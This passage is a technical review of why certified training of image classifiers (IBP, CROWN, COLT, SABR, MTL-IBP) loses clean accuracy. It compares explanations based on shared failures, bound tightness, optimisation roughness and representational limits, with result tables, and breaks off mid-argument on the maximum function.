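If some images are impossible to classify robustly, different certified networks should fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues checked this for six certified methods. On MNIST at radius 0.3, each network fails to certify about 6% of the 10,000 test images, and all six fail on the same 452. If the failures were independent, the chance of all six failing on a given image would be about one in 17 million, so we would expect no shared failures in the test set.

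| Dataset and radius | Certified by none | Expected if independent | Certified by all six | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

The choice of verifier does not explain the overlap, since two leading verifiers disagreed on only 15 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. The failures are mostly misclassifications or successful attacks, rather than cases where the verifier could not find a proof. On MNIST at 0.3, this is true of 545 of the 610 digits that the MTL-IBP network fails to certify. Network size also matters little. A five-layer network trained with IBP shares 526 of the 620 failures of its seven-layer counterpart, compared with the 48 expected if their failures were independent.

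Mao and colleagues suggest that each input may have an intrinsic difficulty. That is plausible for MNIST, where the adversarially trained networks fail about as often as the certified ones, and attacks defeat the better of the two on 498 digits. However, finding more shared failures than independence would predict is weak evidence, because any two classifiers trained on the same images, robust or not, will tend to fail on the same ones. All six methods also use interval bounds in their loss, and the networks in the table share one architecture and one initialisation scheme, so a weakness common to the methods would also produce shared failures.

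If the attack results are reliable, at least some of the shared failures on CIFAR-10 must come from the method. At 2/255, all six networks fail to certify the same 2,350 images, but the larger network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness* fails under attack on only 1,738. That network therefore withstands the attack on at least 612 of the 2,350. Images that are hard to certify are also often easy to classify. At 8/255, the adversarially trained EDAC network misclassifies 2,105 clean images, so it correctly classifies at least 3,101 of the 5,206 that no certified network certifies. A direct test would be to count how many of the shared failures an adversarially trained network of the same design classifies correctly under attack.

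### How much of the loss robustness can explain

The argument from fragile features applies to every robust classifier, so it can't explain why adversarially trained networks lose much less clean accuracy than equally robust certified ones. On CNN7, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points at 2/255 and by 12.6 at 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues had found the same losses, to a tenth of a point, on a residual network seven years earlier. These figures are a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy is lost to robustness with that kind of training, although better training can probably reduce the loss.

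Certified training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 37 points, 24 more than PGD training does. The PGD and MTL-IBP networks have nearly the same measured robust error, about 64%, so robustness cannot account for those 24 points unless attacks miss a great many of the PGD network's weaknesses. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, the MTL-IBP network has more natural error and less boundary error than the PGD network.

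A certified network may also have to give up features that are stable but that the verifier cannot prove stable. A defender of the view could extend the argument to this loss, but it would come from the need for a proof rather than from robustness itself.

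## The view that interval bounds over-constrain the weights

Another explanation attributes the lost accuracy to the bounds used in training. Loose bounds raise the certified loss, so training can lower that loss by moving the weights into an arrangement for which IBP is accurate. Mao and colleagues argue in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (ICLR 2024) that such arrangements are very restrictive, and that a network pushed towards them fits the data less well. The current version of the paper, from November 2026, revises several theorems and formalises them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

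### How IBP loses cancellation

The argument starts with linear networks, which have layers of weights but no activation functions. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x. Each input affects each output along several paths, one through every hidden neuron, and the effect along a path is the product of its two weights. Paths with opposite signs partly cancel, so the true effect of an input on an output is the sum over all the paths, signs included. IBP adds up only the sizes of the path effects, so nothing cancels. The radius of the output box is therefore

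exact: |W₂W₁|ε

IBP: |W₂||W₁|ε,

where ε is a vector with the perturbation radius in every entry. Both boxes have the same centre, the network's output at x, so all the looseness is in the radius. Deeper linear networks have the same two formulas with longer products.

Suppose one hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁, which can change by up to 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and adds the two radii to get 4ε. Half of that comes from x₂, which has no effect on the output.

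Mao and colleagues define the tightness τ of an output as its exact radius divided by IBP's radius. In the example τ is 0.5. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its bounds are far too wide. Rearranging the definition gives

IBP radius = exact radius / τ.

Training can thus narrow the IBP bounds by shrinking the exact radius or by raising the tightness τ. Shrinking the exact radius makes the network less sensitive to perturbations, which is the goal of the training. Raising τ only makes IBP a more accurate measure of the existing sensitivity. Tightness is also different from bound width, though some papers use "tightness" for both. For example, halving all the weights in one layer of a linear network halves both the exact and IBP radii, so the bounds get narrower but τ stays the same.

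Two networks that compute the same function can have different tightness. If both hidden neurons in the example computed x₁, the output would still be 2x₁, but IBP would give a radius of 2ε and τ would be 1.

Networks start training with very loose bounds. In a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons and random Gaussian weights, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and adding layers lowers it further.

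### Tightness in ReLU networks

Computing the exact output box of a ReLU network is intractable, so Mao and colleagues use a local version of tightness. At almost any image, a small enough perturbation switches no neuron on or off. Within that small region the network is linear, and its inactive neurons contribute nothing. For a network with one hidden layer, local tightness is

τ(x) = |W₂DW₁|**1** / (|W₂|D|W₁|**1**),

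with one value per output. Here D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active at x and a 0 for each inactive one, and **1** is a vector of ones.

Local tightness can change from image to image, for example if each hidden neuron in the earlier example has a ReLU. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden neurons receive 3 and 1, so both are active and τ is still 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the second neuron receives −1 and switches off. The output is then x₁ + x₂, which can actually move by 2ε in either direction, so IBP is exact and τ is 1.

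Mao and colleagues tested the local measure at realistic perturbation sizes on CNN3, a three-layer convolutional network. They compared it with the true tightness, which they computed by mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but slow method. For MNIST networks trained at radius 0.05, the relative error was below 0.5% up to that radius and reached 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for a PGD-trained network, while the local measure was about 1.2% too high for an IBP-trained one. These errors are small compared with the differences between training methods. However, the CIFAR-10 check may not reach the larger of the two usual radii, 8/255. The paper gives 0.01 as an example of a radius above 8/255, but 8/255 is about 0.031, and 0.01 is only a little above 2/255.

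### When IBP is exact

In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact if no two paths between the same input and output have effects of opposite sign. Networks with no negative weights satisfy this condition, but so do some networks with negative weights, because two negative weights on the same path produce a positive effect.

The condition restricts which functions the two layers can compute together. For any two inputs and any two outputs, four entries of the product W₂W₁ link the inputs to the outputs. If IBP is exact and none of the weights connecting these inputs and outputs is zero, an even number of those four entries are negative.

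Four paths connect the two inputs to the two outputs through any one hidden neuron. These paths use only four weights, and each weight belongs to two paths, so the product of the four path effects is a square and therefore positive. When IBP is exact, each entry of W₂W₁ has the same sign as the paths it sums, so the product of the four entries must be positive too.

The sum and the difference of two pixels break this rule because their weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), contain a single negative entry. A two-layer linear network whose weights are all non-zero therefore cannot have exact IBP bounds if it outputs both the overall brightness of two pixels and the contrast between them.

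In a product with d rows and d columns, the signs in the first row and first column determine all the others. The entry in the second row and second column completes a block of four whose other three signs are known, which fixes its sign. The same reasoning fixes the remaining signs one by one. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are therefore free. For d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100, which allows about half a million of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sign patterns.

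In a matrix that obeys the rule, every row of signs either matches the first row or is its opposite. If the outputs were class scores, they would fall into two groups, and brightening a given pixel would push all the scores in a group in the same direction. The entries could still have any size, so the classes could differ in how strongly they responded. With more than two layers, more paths connect each input to each output, and all of them have to agree in sign.

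The sign count depends heavily on the assumption that no weight is zero. A conference poster by Mao and colleagues omits this assumption and gives the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4) as a product for which IBP cannot be exact. But IBP is exact if the first layer copies the two inputs, using weights of 1 and 0, and the second layer is the matrix itself, because each input then reaches each output along a single path and there is nothing to cancel. The current version of the theorem includes the assumption.

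A linear network can therefore avoid the restriction on signs if it has enough zero weights. A ReLU network that did the same would presumably be less expressive, since a layer that only copies its input adds nothing to what the network can compute. Convolutional layers fall somewhere in between. Their weight matrices are mostly zeros, because each neuron connects to a small patch of the image, but neighbouring patches overlap and create many paths between the same input and output. The figure of 19 signs in 100 shows how strict exactness can be, but it does not measure how much freedom CNN7 loses.

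### Why IBP training should raise tightness

Few networks will have exact IBP bounds by chance, so the explanation also needs training to push networks towards them. Mao and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for linear networks. Let R(ε) be the average certified loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary clean loss and R(ε) − R(0) is the extra loss due to perturbations. Under the assumptions below,

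⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0,

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. In other words, a small step that reduces the extra loss as steeply as possible will not lower tightness, and will usually raise it.

Write W* for the exact matrix |W_L⋯W₁| and W† for IBP's matrix |W_L|⋯|W₁|. The theorem assumes the following:

- Every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1.
- Tightness has the same positive value τ for every pair of input and output, so W* = τW†, and this remains true for nearby weights. No entry of W† is zero.
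- The entries of W* are much less sensitive to the weights than the entries of W†. More exactly, divide the length of each entry's gradient by the entry itself. The result for W* must be at most c times the result for W†, where c is less than 1 and satisfies 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c. Here M is the largest row sum of W*, which is the furthest any output can move when every input moves by 1.

The theorem rests on τ being the ratio of W* to W†. If changes to the weights hardly affect W*, raising τ means shrinking W†. Shrinking W† narrows the interval bounds, which lowers the extra loss by more than any small change in the outputs can raise it.

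The theorem doesn't guarantee that tightness τ rises over a training run, because it leaves out the clean loss, R(0). The gradient of the certified loss is the gradient of R(0) plus the gradient of R(ε) − R(0), the term IBP adds to ordinary training. The theorem covers only this added term, and reducing the clean loss could lower tightness.

The third assumption is also very demanding. With M = 10, the exact entries have to be about 22 times less sensitive than IBP's, relative to their size. The assumption can never hold in a two-layer linear network. There, an entry of W* is the absolute value of a sum of products, and the matching entry of W† is the sum of the absolute values of those products. The derivative with respect to any one weight has the same size for both entries, so their gradients are equally long. Since the entry of W* is never larger than that of W†, its gradient is at least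 as long relative to its size, and no c below 1 satisfies the assumption. The theorem can therefore apply only to networks with three or more layers. The Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that trained networks come close to meeting them. The evidence that IBP training raises tightness is mainly experimental.

### Tightness and accuracy in trained networks

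The experiments leave little doubt that tightness does rise. Mao and colleagues trained CNN3 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, SABR and IBP, at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 (about 13/255). Under IBP and SABR, tightness increased with the radius until the bounds were nearly exact (τ = 0.98). PGD training barely changed it, although PGD also trains networks to resist perturbations. Under SABR, tightness depended mostly on the size of the small box it propagates, and much less on the full perturbation radius. These results are good evidence that the interval bounds, rather than robustness, cause the rise.

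Clean accuracy fell severely as tightness rose. At radii up to 0.005, the networks with the tightest bounds also had lower certified accuracy, because they misclassified so many images. From 0.01 upwards, they had higher certified accuracy, because the tighter bounds more than made up for those errors. The sweep cannot show how much of the fall in clean accuracy was due to tightness, because the radius grew at the same time, and a larger radius lowers clean accuracy even under adversarial training.

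Comparing methods at a fixed radius avoids that problem. Mao and colleagues measured five methods, including COLT and IBP-R, on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. COLT, developed by Balunović and Vechev, combines adversarial training with a relaxation more precise than intervals. It works through the network layer by layer and does not use IBP bounds. IBP-R trains against attacks and uses IBP bounds only as a weak regulariser.

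| Radius | Training | Tightness τ | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

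At both radii, clean accuracy falls with every increase in tightness from one network to the next. Tightness varies widely. At 8/255, IBP's output box is about 140 times too wide for the PGD network but only 2% too wide for the IBP network. Mao and colleagues conclude that training for tightness lowers accuracy, and that such high tightness is generally unnecessary for robustness. Their case is strong at 2/255, where the IBP network's clean accuracy is 18.2 points below the PGD network's. Of those points, 12.6 are lost between SABR and IBP, as tightness rises from 0.182 to 0.803. The two loosest certified networks at this radius also have the highest certified accuracy.

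The *CTBENCH* study later repeated the measurement on CNN7 with six certified methods. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found a perfect negative correlation between tightness and certified accuracy, and the best networks had tightness close to zero. They did not compare tightness with clean accuracy, but at 2/255 the six methods rank the same on clean and certified accuracy, except that SABR and one neighbour swap places. Clean accuracy must therefore also rise almost steadily as tightness falls. The link is much less clear at the larger radii, where networks are far tighter overall and some with similar tightness have quite different certified accuracy.

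### Accuracy lost without high tightness

High tightness cannot be the whole cause of the loss in clean accuracy at 8/255. COLT's tightness at this radius is only 0.057, meaning its IBP bounds are still about 17 times too wide, yet its clean accuracy is 17.6 points below PGD's. That is nearly two thirds of the 27.1-point gap between PGD and IBP. IBP-R, with a tightness of 0.124, loses 17.9 points.

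Small increases in tightness might still matter a great deal when tightness starts near zero. COLT's network is about eight times as tight as PGD's, and Mao and colleagues suggest that a slight increase of this kind may help certification. But results for the other methods don't support the idea that clean accuracy falls by a fixed amount each time tightness is multiplied by the same factor. Going from IBP-R to SABR at 8/255 also multiplies tightness by about eight, yet clean accuracy drops by only 3.2 points. Going from SABR to IBP then lowers it by 6.0 points, while tightness hardly changes.

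The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, while Mao and colleagues trained the other networks themselves, so part of the 17.6-point loss could reflect different training set-ups. Poor tuning could also contribute. But even if retuning raised COLT's accuracy by the nearly 6 points that Kaulen and colleagues gained for CROWN-IBP, without increasing tightness, a loss of more than 11 points would remain.

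Comparing the two radii in the same table gives a second reason for doubt. Between 2/255 and 8/255, tightness rises by 0.05 for COLT, 0.09 for IBP-R and 0.77 for SABR, but they lose almost the same amount of clean accuracy (26.7, 26.8 and 27.4 points). PGD loses 11.9 points over the same range. Something other than the rise in tightness seems to make certified methods lose so much clean accuracy at larger radii.

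Even at 2/255, where tightness and accuracy are closely related, the evidence is a correlation across methods that differ in many other ways. A heavier weight on the certified loss raises tightness, but it may also make training harder or switch off useful neurons, and either could lower accuracy without tightness being the cause. Making IBP-trained networks wider slightly lowers their tightness and raises their accuracy, but wider networks also have more weights to fit the data. A cleaner test would vary tightness without changing the network's size or the certified loss, for example by adding a separate penalty on τ.

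The measurements in *CTBENCH* on MNIST at radius 0.1 count against the explanation that networks become tight just by switching neurons off. Inactive neurons remove paths, so they could make a network tight without restricting the signs of its weights. But the MTL-IBP network has fewer active neurons than the IBP network, and it has lower tightness and higher clean accuracy. In this case at least, the IBP network's extra tightness must come from its weights. It could come from signs that agree or from many weights close to zero, and τ does not distinguish between the two.

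COLT may still be over-constrained, but by a different relaxation. It looks for attacks on the hidden layers, inside a region that encloses every possible output of a layer. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020), which introduces a related method, reports that when such a region is loose, strong attacks are easy to find far from its boundary, and that training on them alone does not guarantee a tighter region. COLT has no loss computed directly from the bounds, so it controls the size of its regions with several regularisation terms. If those terms cause COLT's 17.6-point drop, its weights are restricted too, in a way that τ cannot measure because τ compares only IBP's box with the exact one.

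## The view that the loss is hard to optimise

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, although it should help if loose bounds over-constrain the weights. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations and tested it at radius 0.3. IBP, the loosest of the five, gave the best result. They argue that tighter relaxations make the certified loss harder to optimise with gradient descent.

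| Relaxation | Precision score | Certified (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 95.1 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | 93.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 92.5 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 92.6 |

The precision score measures how tight each relaxation is on one ordinarily trained network, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation radius. The tightness τ of the previous section instead keeps IBP fixed and compares networks. Clean accuracy also falls, by 3.4 points from IBP to DeepZ. Ordinary training of the same network gives 98.7% clean accuracy.

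### The five relaxations

The relaxations differ mainly in how they describe an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u].

- IBP lets the output be anything from 0 to u, regardless of x.
- hBox does the same for unstable neurons, but keeps the exact formula for active neurons and linear layers.
- DeepZ puts the output between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), one through the origin and one through the point (l, 0). Wong and Kolter's backward pass gives the same bounds.
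- CROWN has the same upper line as DeepZ. Its lower line is 0 if −l is at least as large as u, and x otherwise.
- CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for every layer except the last and CROWN for the output. The training method called CROWN-IBP mixes this bound with plain IBP.

All the methods except IBP write an output as a linear function of the neurons before it, replace those neurons with their linear bounds, and repeat this back to the pixels. This lets effects of opposite sign cancel. In the earlier example of two identical neurons, subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0 instead of IBP's [−2, 2].

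### Why a tighter relaxation should do at least as well

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training always found the best weights, a strictly tighter relaxation would give certified accuracy at least as high as a looser one. Suppose relaxation A is strictly tighter than relaxation B, so that on any network A certifies every image that B certifies. On the weights where B certifies the most images, A certifies at least as many, and the best weights for A can only match or raise that number.

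The theorem applies to hBox, which is strictly tighter than IBP. hBox certifies 86.8% of the test images on the IBP-trained network, but only 83.7% on the network trained with hBox. Training with hBox therefore failed to find weights that were better for hBox. The difference was larger on a five-layer fully connected network, where hBox certified 74.0% after IBP training and 57.0% after hBox training. Some of the difference could be overfitting, since these are test figures, but 17 points is a lot for overfitting to explain.

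The theorem does not cover DeepZ or CROWN, which are usually tighter than IBP but not on every network. However, CROWN training did miss better weights, since CROWN certifies 74.0% of the images on the convolutional network trained with DeepZ and 70.2% on the one trained with CROWN. The theorem also does not cover clean accuracy, because the weights with the highest certified accuracy may not have the highest clean accuracy.

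### Bounds that jump

With some relaxations, a tiny change in the weights can change the bounds abruptly. Consider the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a single trainable weight w between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input lies in [w − 1, w + 1], so the neuron is unstable. When w is zero or negative, CROWN bounds the ReLU below by 0, which gives the correct lower bound of 1 on y. When w is positive, CROWN uses the line x + w instead, and the lower bound on y becomes w. As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum of y is still 1.

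Suppose gradient ascent on this bound starts from w = 0.1. The slope there is +1, so w increases, and the bound reaches 1 only at w = 1. Decreasing w by 0.1 would have been enough, but the gradient depends only on the slope at the current weight and does not reflect the jump.

hBox jumps when an unstable neuron becomes active. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox gives a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become active, hBox uses their exact formulas, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP and DeepZ never jump. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as a neuron becomes active and to 0 as it dies, so the two lines merge smoothly into the exact function.

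Jovanović and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained five-layer MNIST network. As they shifted its first-layer weights, the bounds from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) jumped, CROWN's most often, while those from IBP and DeepZ did not.

They also tested the effect of jumps more directly, by making IBP worse on purpose. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by 1 at each end, and certified accuracy fell to 80.0%. Other versions varied the widening between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern, which gave tighter bounds than the constant widening but made them jump. With the fewest jumps, certified accuracy was 81.8%, and with the most it was 57.0%, averaged over four seeds. The sawtooth versions were about equally tight, so this is good evidence that jumps alone can badly harm training. When the widening was at most 0.01, the jumps made no clear difference.

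### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ's bounds are continuous, yet DeepZ did worst on the convolutional network. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity, which is how non-linearly the bounds depend on the weights. They shift the first-layer weights by an amount δ along the gradient and write each output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have.

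For IBP and hBox the degree is 1, so the bounds are made of straight pieces. In DeepZ, every unstable neuron has a slope of u/(u − l), which puts δ in a denominator. A linear layer then adds up to M such fractions, where M is the number of neurons per layer, and the common denominator can have M times the degree. The next ReLU can triple the degree again. The result is a maximum degree of

2 · 3^B · M^(B+1),

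where B is the number of ReLU and linear layer pairs after the second linear layer. CROWN has the same maximum. For the five-layer network, with up to 400 neurons per layer, it is about 1.4 trillion. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, but this is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much simpler. CROWN-IBP (R) is also highly sensitive, and it jumps as well, yet it beats DeepZ by 5.6 points. Its maximum degree is lower, which may be why.

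*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured the roughness of the loss during training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. IBP started with the highest training loss, at 1.64 compared with 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 0.85 for Wong and Kolter's relaxation, but ended with the lowest test error. With the other two relaxations, which are tighter, the loss varied much more along each gradient step, and successive gradients often pointed in quite different directions.

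Lee and colleagues trace this to the slopes of the linear bounds. They prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between steps, and most of that limit comes from terms that depend on how the slopes change with the weights. IBP's bounds are flat, so these terms are zero. The proof assumes that the rest of the bound varies smoothly, but Jovanović and colleagues point out that this is false for discontinuous relaxations.

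They then designed a relaxation that is both tight and smooth by choosing CROWN's lower slopes with one gradient step, which tends to set the slopes to zero. The table gives clean accuracy on their shallower CIFAR-10 network, with certified accuracy in brackets.

| Relaxation | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.0 (44.6) | 44.3 (29.1) |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 67.5 (49.9) | 38.6 (24.6) |
| Wong and Kolter | 71.2 (51.5) | 43.2 (27.0) |
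| Lee and colleagues | 68.5 (50.6) | 44.0 (30.3) |

The puzzle does not arise at a radius of 2/255, where every tighter relaxation beats IBP on both measures. Jovanović and colleagues also rarely saw it at small radii. On their fully connected MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, CROWN had 98.6% clean accuracy and IBP had 94.8%.

On a deeper network at 8/255, Lee and colleagues' relaxation improved on their IBP baseline, raising clean accuracy from 40.5% to 49.2% and certified accuracy from 29.1% to 31.6%. However, that baseline was weak, as tuned IBP on CNN7 reaches 48.5% clean and 35.3% certified accuracy in *CTBENCH*.

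### Repairs that cause new problems

Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove the jumps from CROWN by fixing its lower line at x, so that it no longer switches. The bound then jumps when a neuron dies, because the lower line goes from x to 0. Using x for dead neurons too makes the bound continuous but much looser, since a neuron that always outputs zero now has a negative lower bound. Both versions trained worse than CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues also tried many other combinations of lines, some of which improved on the original relaxation, but none beat IBP.

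The ranking mostly held when the initial weights, optimiser, learning rate or amount of training data changed. One exception was on the fully connected network, where doubling the learning rate put CROWN-IBP (R) nine points ahead of IBP.

### Over-regularisation as a rival explanation

Tighter relaxations may instead over-regularise the network by keeping its weights too small. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) suggested this in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, after training a four-layer MNIST network with the method of Wong and Kolter's group while raising the radius to 0.3. The weights of the second convolutional layer did not grow, and from a radius of about 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error did not rise much.

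This cannot explain hBox's poor result, because hBox's certified loss is never higher than IBP's on the same network. It is a more plausible explanation for CROWN and for Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which give very poor bounds on some networks where IBP gives good ones. On an IBP-trained MNIST network at 0.3, Zhang and colleagues measured a certified error of 10.68% with IBP, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's relaxation. Training with either of the last two would penalise such a network heavily.

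Small weights could also be a symptom of poor optimisation. Lee and colleagues suggest that training with tight bounds settles early on weights that suit a small radius, and that the rough loss then prevents it from reaching weights that suit a large one. Results for CROWN-IBP, which starts with the tight bound and gradually shifts to IBP's, are consistent with this. At a radius of 8/255, it had 46.0% clean accuracy, compared with 40.6% when Lee and colleagues kept the tight bound throughout. At 2/255, where the rough loss seems to matter less, the shift lowered clean accuracy from 71.0% to 64.2%.

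### Smoothing the loss

If roughness is the problem, smoothing the loss should make tight relaxations work better. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings, drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere and has less sharp local minima. Too much averaging also flattens the useful minima.

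Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. PGPE compares the loss after adding random noise to the weights with the loss after subtracting the same noise from the original weights. It needs no gradients, but it used 256 noisy copies of the network per step, and some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. RGS averages the gradients at just two noisy copies.

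On CNN3, a three-layer network with about 5,000 weights, smoothing reversed the ranking of IBP and CROWN. For MNIST at 0.1, ordinary training gave a certified accuracy of 91.23% with IBP and 90.04% with CROWN. With RGS, IBP fell to 90.46% and CROWN rose to 91.88%. Smoothing therefore helped CROWN, which has a rough loss, but not IBP, whose loss was already smooth, as the optimisation account predicts.

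The next table shows CIFAR-10 results, with RGS as the smoothing method. CNN5 is a five-layer network with 281,000 weights. A complete verifier checked every network, so the certified figures do not depend on the relaxation used in training.

| Network and radius | Training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3, 2/255 | IBP | 48.05 | 37.69 |
| | CROWN | 47.70 | 36.72 |
| | CROWN, smoothed | 54.93 | 41.14 |
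| CNN5, 2/255 | IBP | 54.92 | 45.36 |
| | CROWN | 65.43 | 53.16 |
| | MTL-IBP | 67.03 | 53.81 |
| | CROWN, smoothed | 67.88 | 54.91 |
| CNN5, 8/255 | IBP | 41.05 | 29.12 |
| | MTL-IBP | 44.53 | 29.62 |
| | CROWN, smoothed | 40.10 | 25.25 |
| | CROWN, smoothed, from IBP weights | 41.66 | 29.25 |

At 2/255, smoothing raised CROWN's clean accuracy by 7.2 points on CNN3 but by only 2.5 on CNN5. Without smoothing, CROWN was already 10.5 points ahead of IBP on CNN5, so most of the gain over IBP there comes from the tighter bounds.

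At 8/255, smoothed CROWN was worse than plain IBP on both measures. CROWN with PGPE also did worse on CNN3, reaching 22.19% certified accuracy compared with 25.72% for ordinary IBP. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks need stronger regularisation at large radii than CROWN provides, because more neurons are unstable and proofs become harder. But starting from IBP-trained weights recovered four points of certified accuracy, so smoothing evidently had not removed all the difficulty of finding good weights.

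RGS handles jumps poorly because it averages slopes. In the one-neuron example, CROWN's bound has slope 0 to the left of the jump and slope 1 to the right, so any average of the two is at least zero, even though the smoothed bound falls steeply at the jump. PGPE detects the fall because it compares values on both sides. The gains from RGS may therefore come more from reduced sensitivity than from the removal of jumps. Balauca and colleagues also say that other, unknown causes may contribute to the puzzle.

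These methods have not been used on the standard network because they take too much compute. The published times per epoch imply that smoothed CROWN takes about 350 GPU-hours to train CNN5 on CIFAR-10, while IBP takes one. CROWN itself accounts for most of the compute, and Balauca and colleagues found it infeasible on CNN7. Melis and colleagues note that all recent leading methods still have IBP at their core, and De Palma attributes IBP's popularity to its favourable optimisation properties.

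### Accuracy lost with IBP's smooth loss

A CNN7 trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has clean accuracy 43 points lower than one trained normally. IBP's bounds are continuous and have the lowest possible sensitivity, so discontinuity and sensitivity can't be the direct cause of that drop. IBP training could still be hard to optimise for other reasons, such as very wide bounds at the start.

Theory gives only limited reassurance that the loss can be optimised. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove that IBP training can reach zero certified error on the training set with high probability. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights, trained only in its first layer on a two-class problem. Training must follow the gradient in infinitely small steps, and no two training inputs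 may become parallel vectors under any permitted perturbation. The network must also be very wide and the perturbation radius very small. The largest radius allowed shrinks with the cube of the number of training images, and above it the theorem gives no guarantee for a network of any width.

Wang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten twos from fives. At radius 0.04, even a network with 80,000 hidden neurons stayed far from zero certified training error, and at larger radii the trained networks did no better than random guessing. But they kept the radius fixed from the start. When the radius is ramped up during training, the much deeper CNN7 reaches over 98% certified test accuracy on all ten digits at radius 0.1, so the failure at 0.04 is probably due to the shallow network or the fixed radius. These results don't show whether IBP training on CNN7 finds the best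 available weights.

Rough losses may still lower clean accuracy indirectly, by making it impractical to train with tighter bounds than IBP's. The effect is clear for plain IBP at 2/255, where its clean accuracy on CNN5 is 13 points lower than smoothed CROWN's. MTL-IBP comes within 0.9 points of smoothed CROWN without using a tighter relaxation than IBP. At 8/255, where certified training lowers clean accuracy the most, smoothed CROWN has not yet beaten MTL-IBP.

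## The view that certifiable networks cannot represent the needed functions

Certified training may lose accuracy because no ReLU network can compute an accurate classifier in a form that loose bounds can certify. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that IBP has limits of this kind even for three points on a line, and offer this as the explanation for the accuracy gap. Other theorems seem to prove the opposite, that IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function.

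Most of the theorems address only whether a suitable network exists, not how large it must be or whether gradient descent can find it. A certifiable network could exist but need more neurons than any computer can hold, or it could fit into CNN7 but training might still fail to find it.

### The maximum of two numbers

A network can compute the larger of two numbers with a single ReLU:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

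The ReLU adds the difference if x is larger and nothing otherwise. When both inputs lie in [0, 1], the true output does too.

IBP bounds x − y to [−1, 1] and ReLU(x − y) to [0, 1]. Adding y, which is also in [0, 1], gives [0, 2]. The sum can't actually reach 2, because y and x − y would both have to be 1, which would make x equal to 2, and x is at most 1.

The triangle relaxation is the tightest one that treats each neuron separately. For an input z in [−1, 1], its upper line is (z + 1)/2, so the output is at most

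y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 when x and y are both 1. At that point the ReLU's input is 0 and its true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5.

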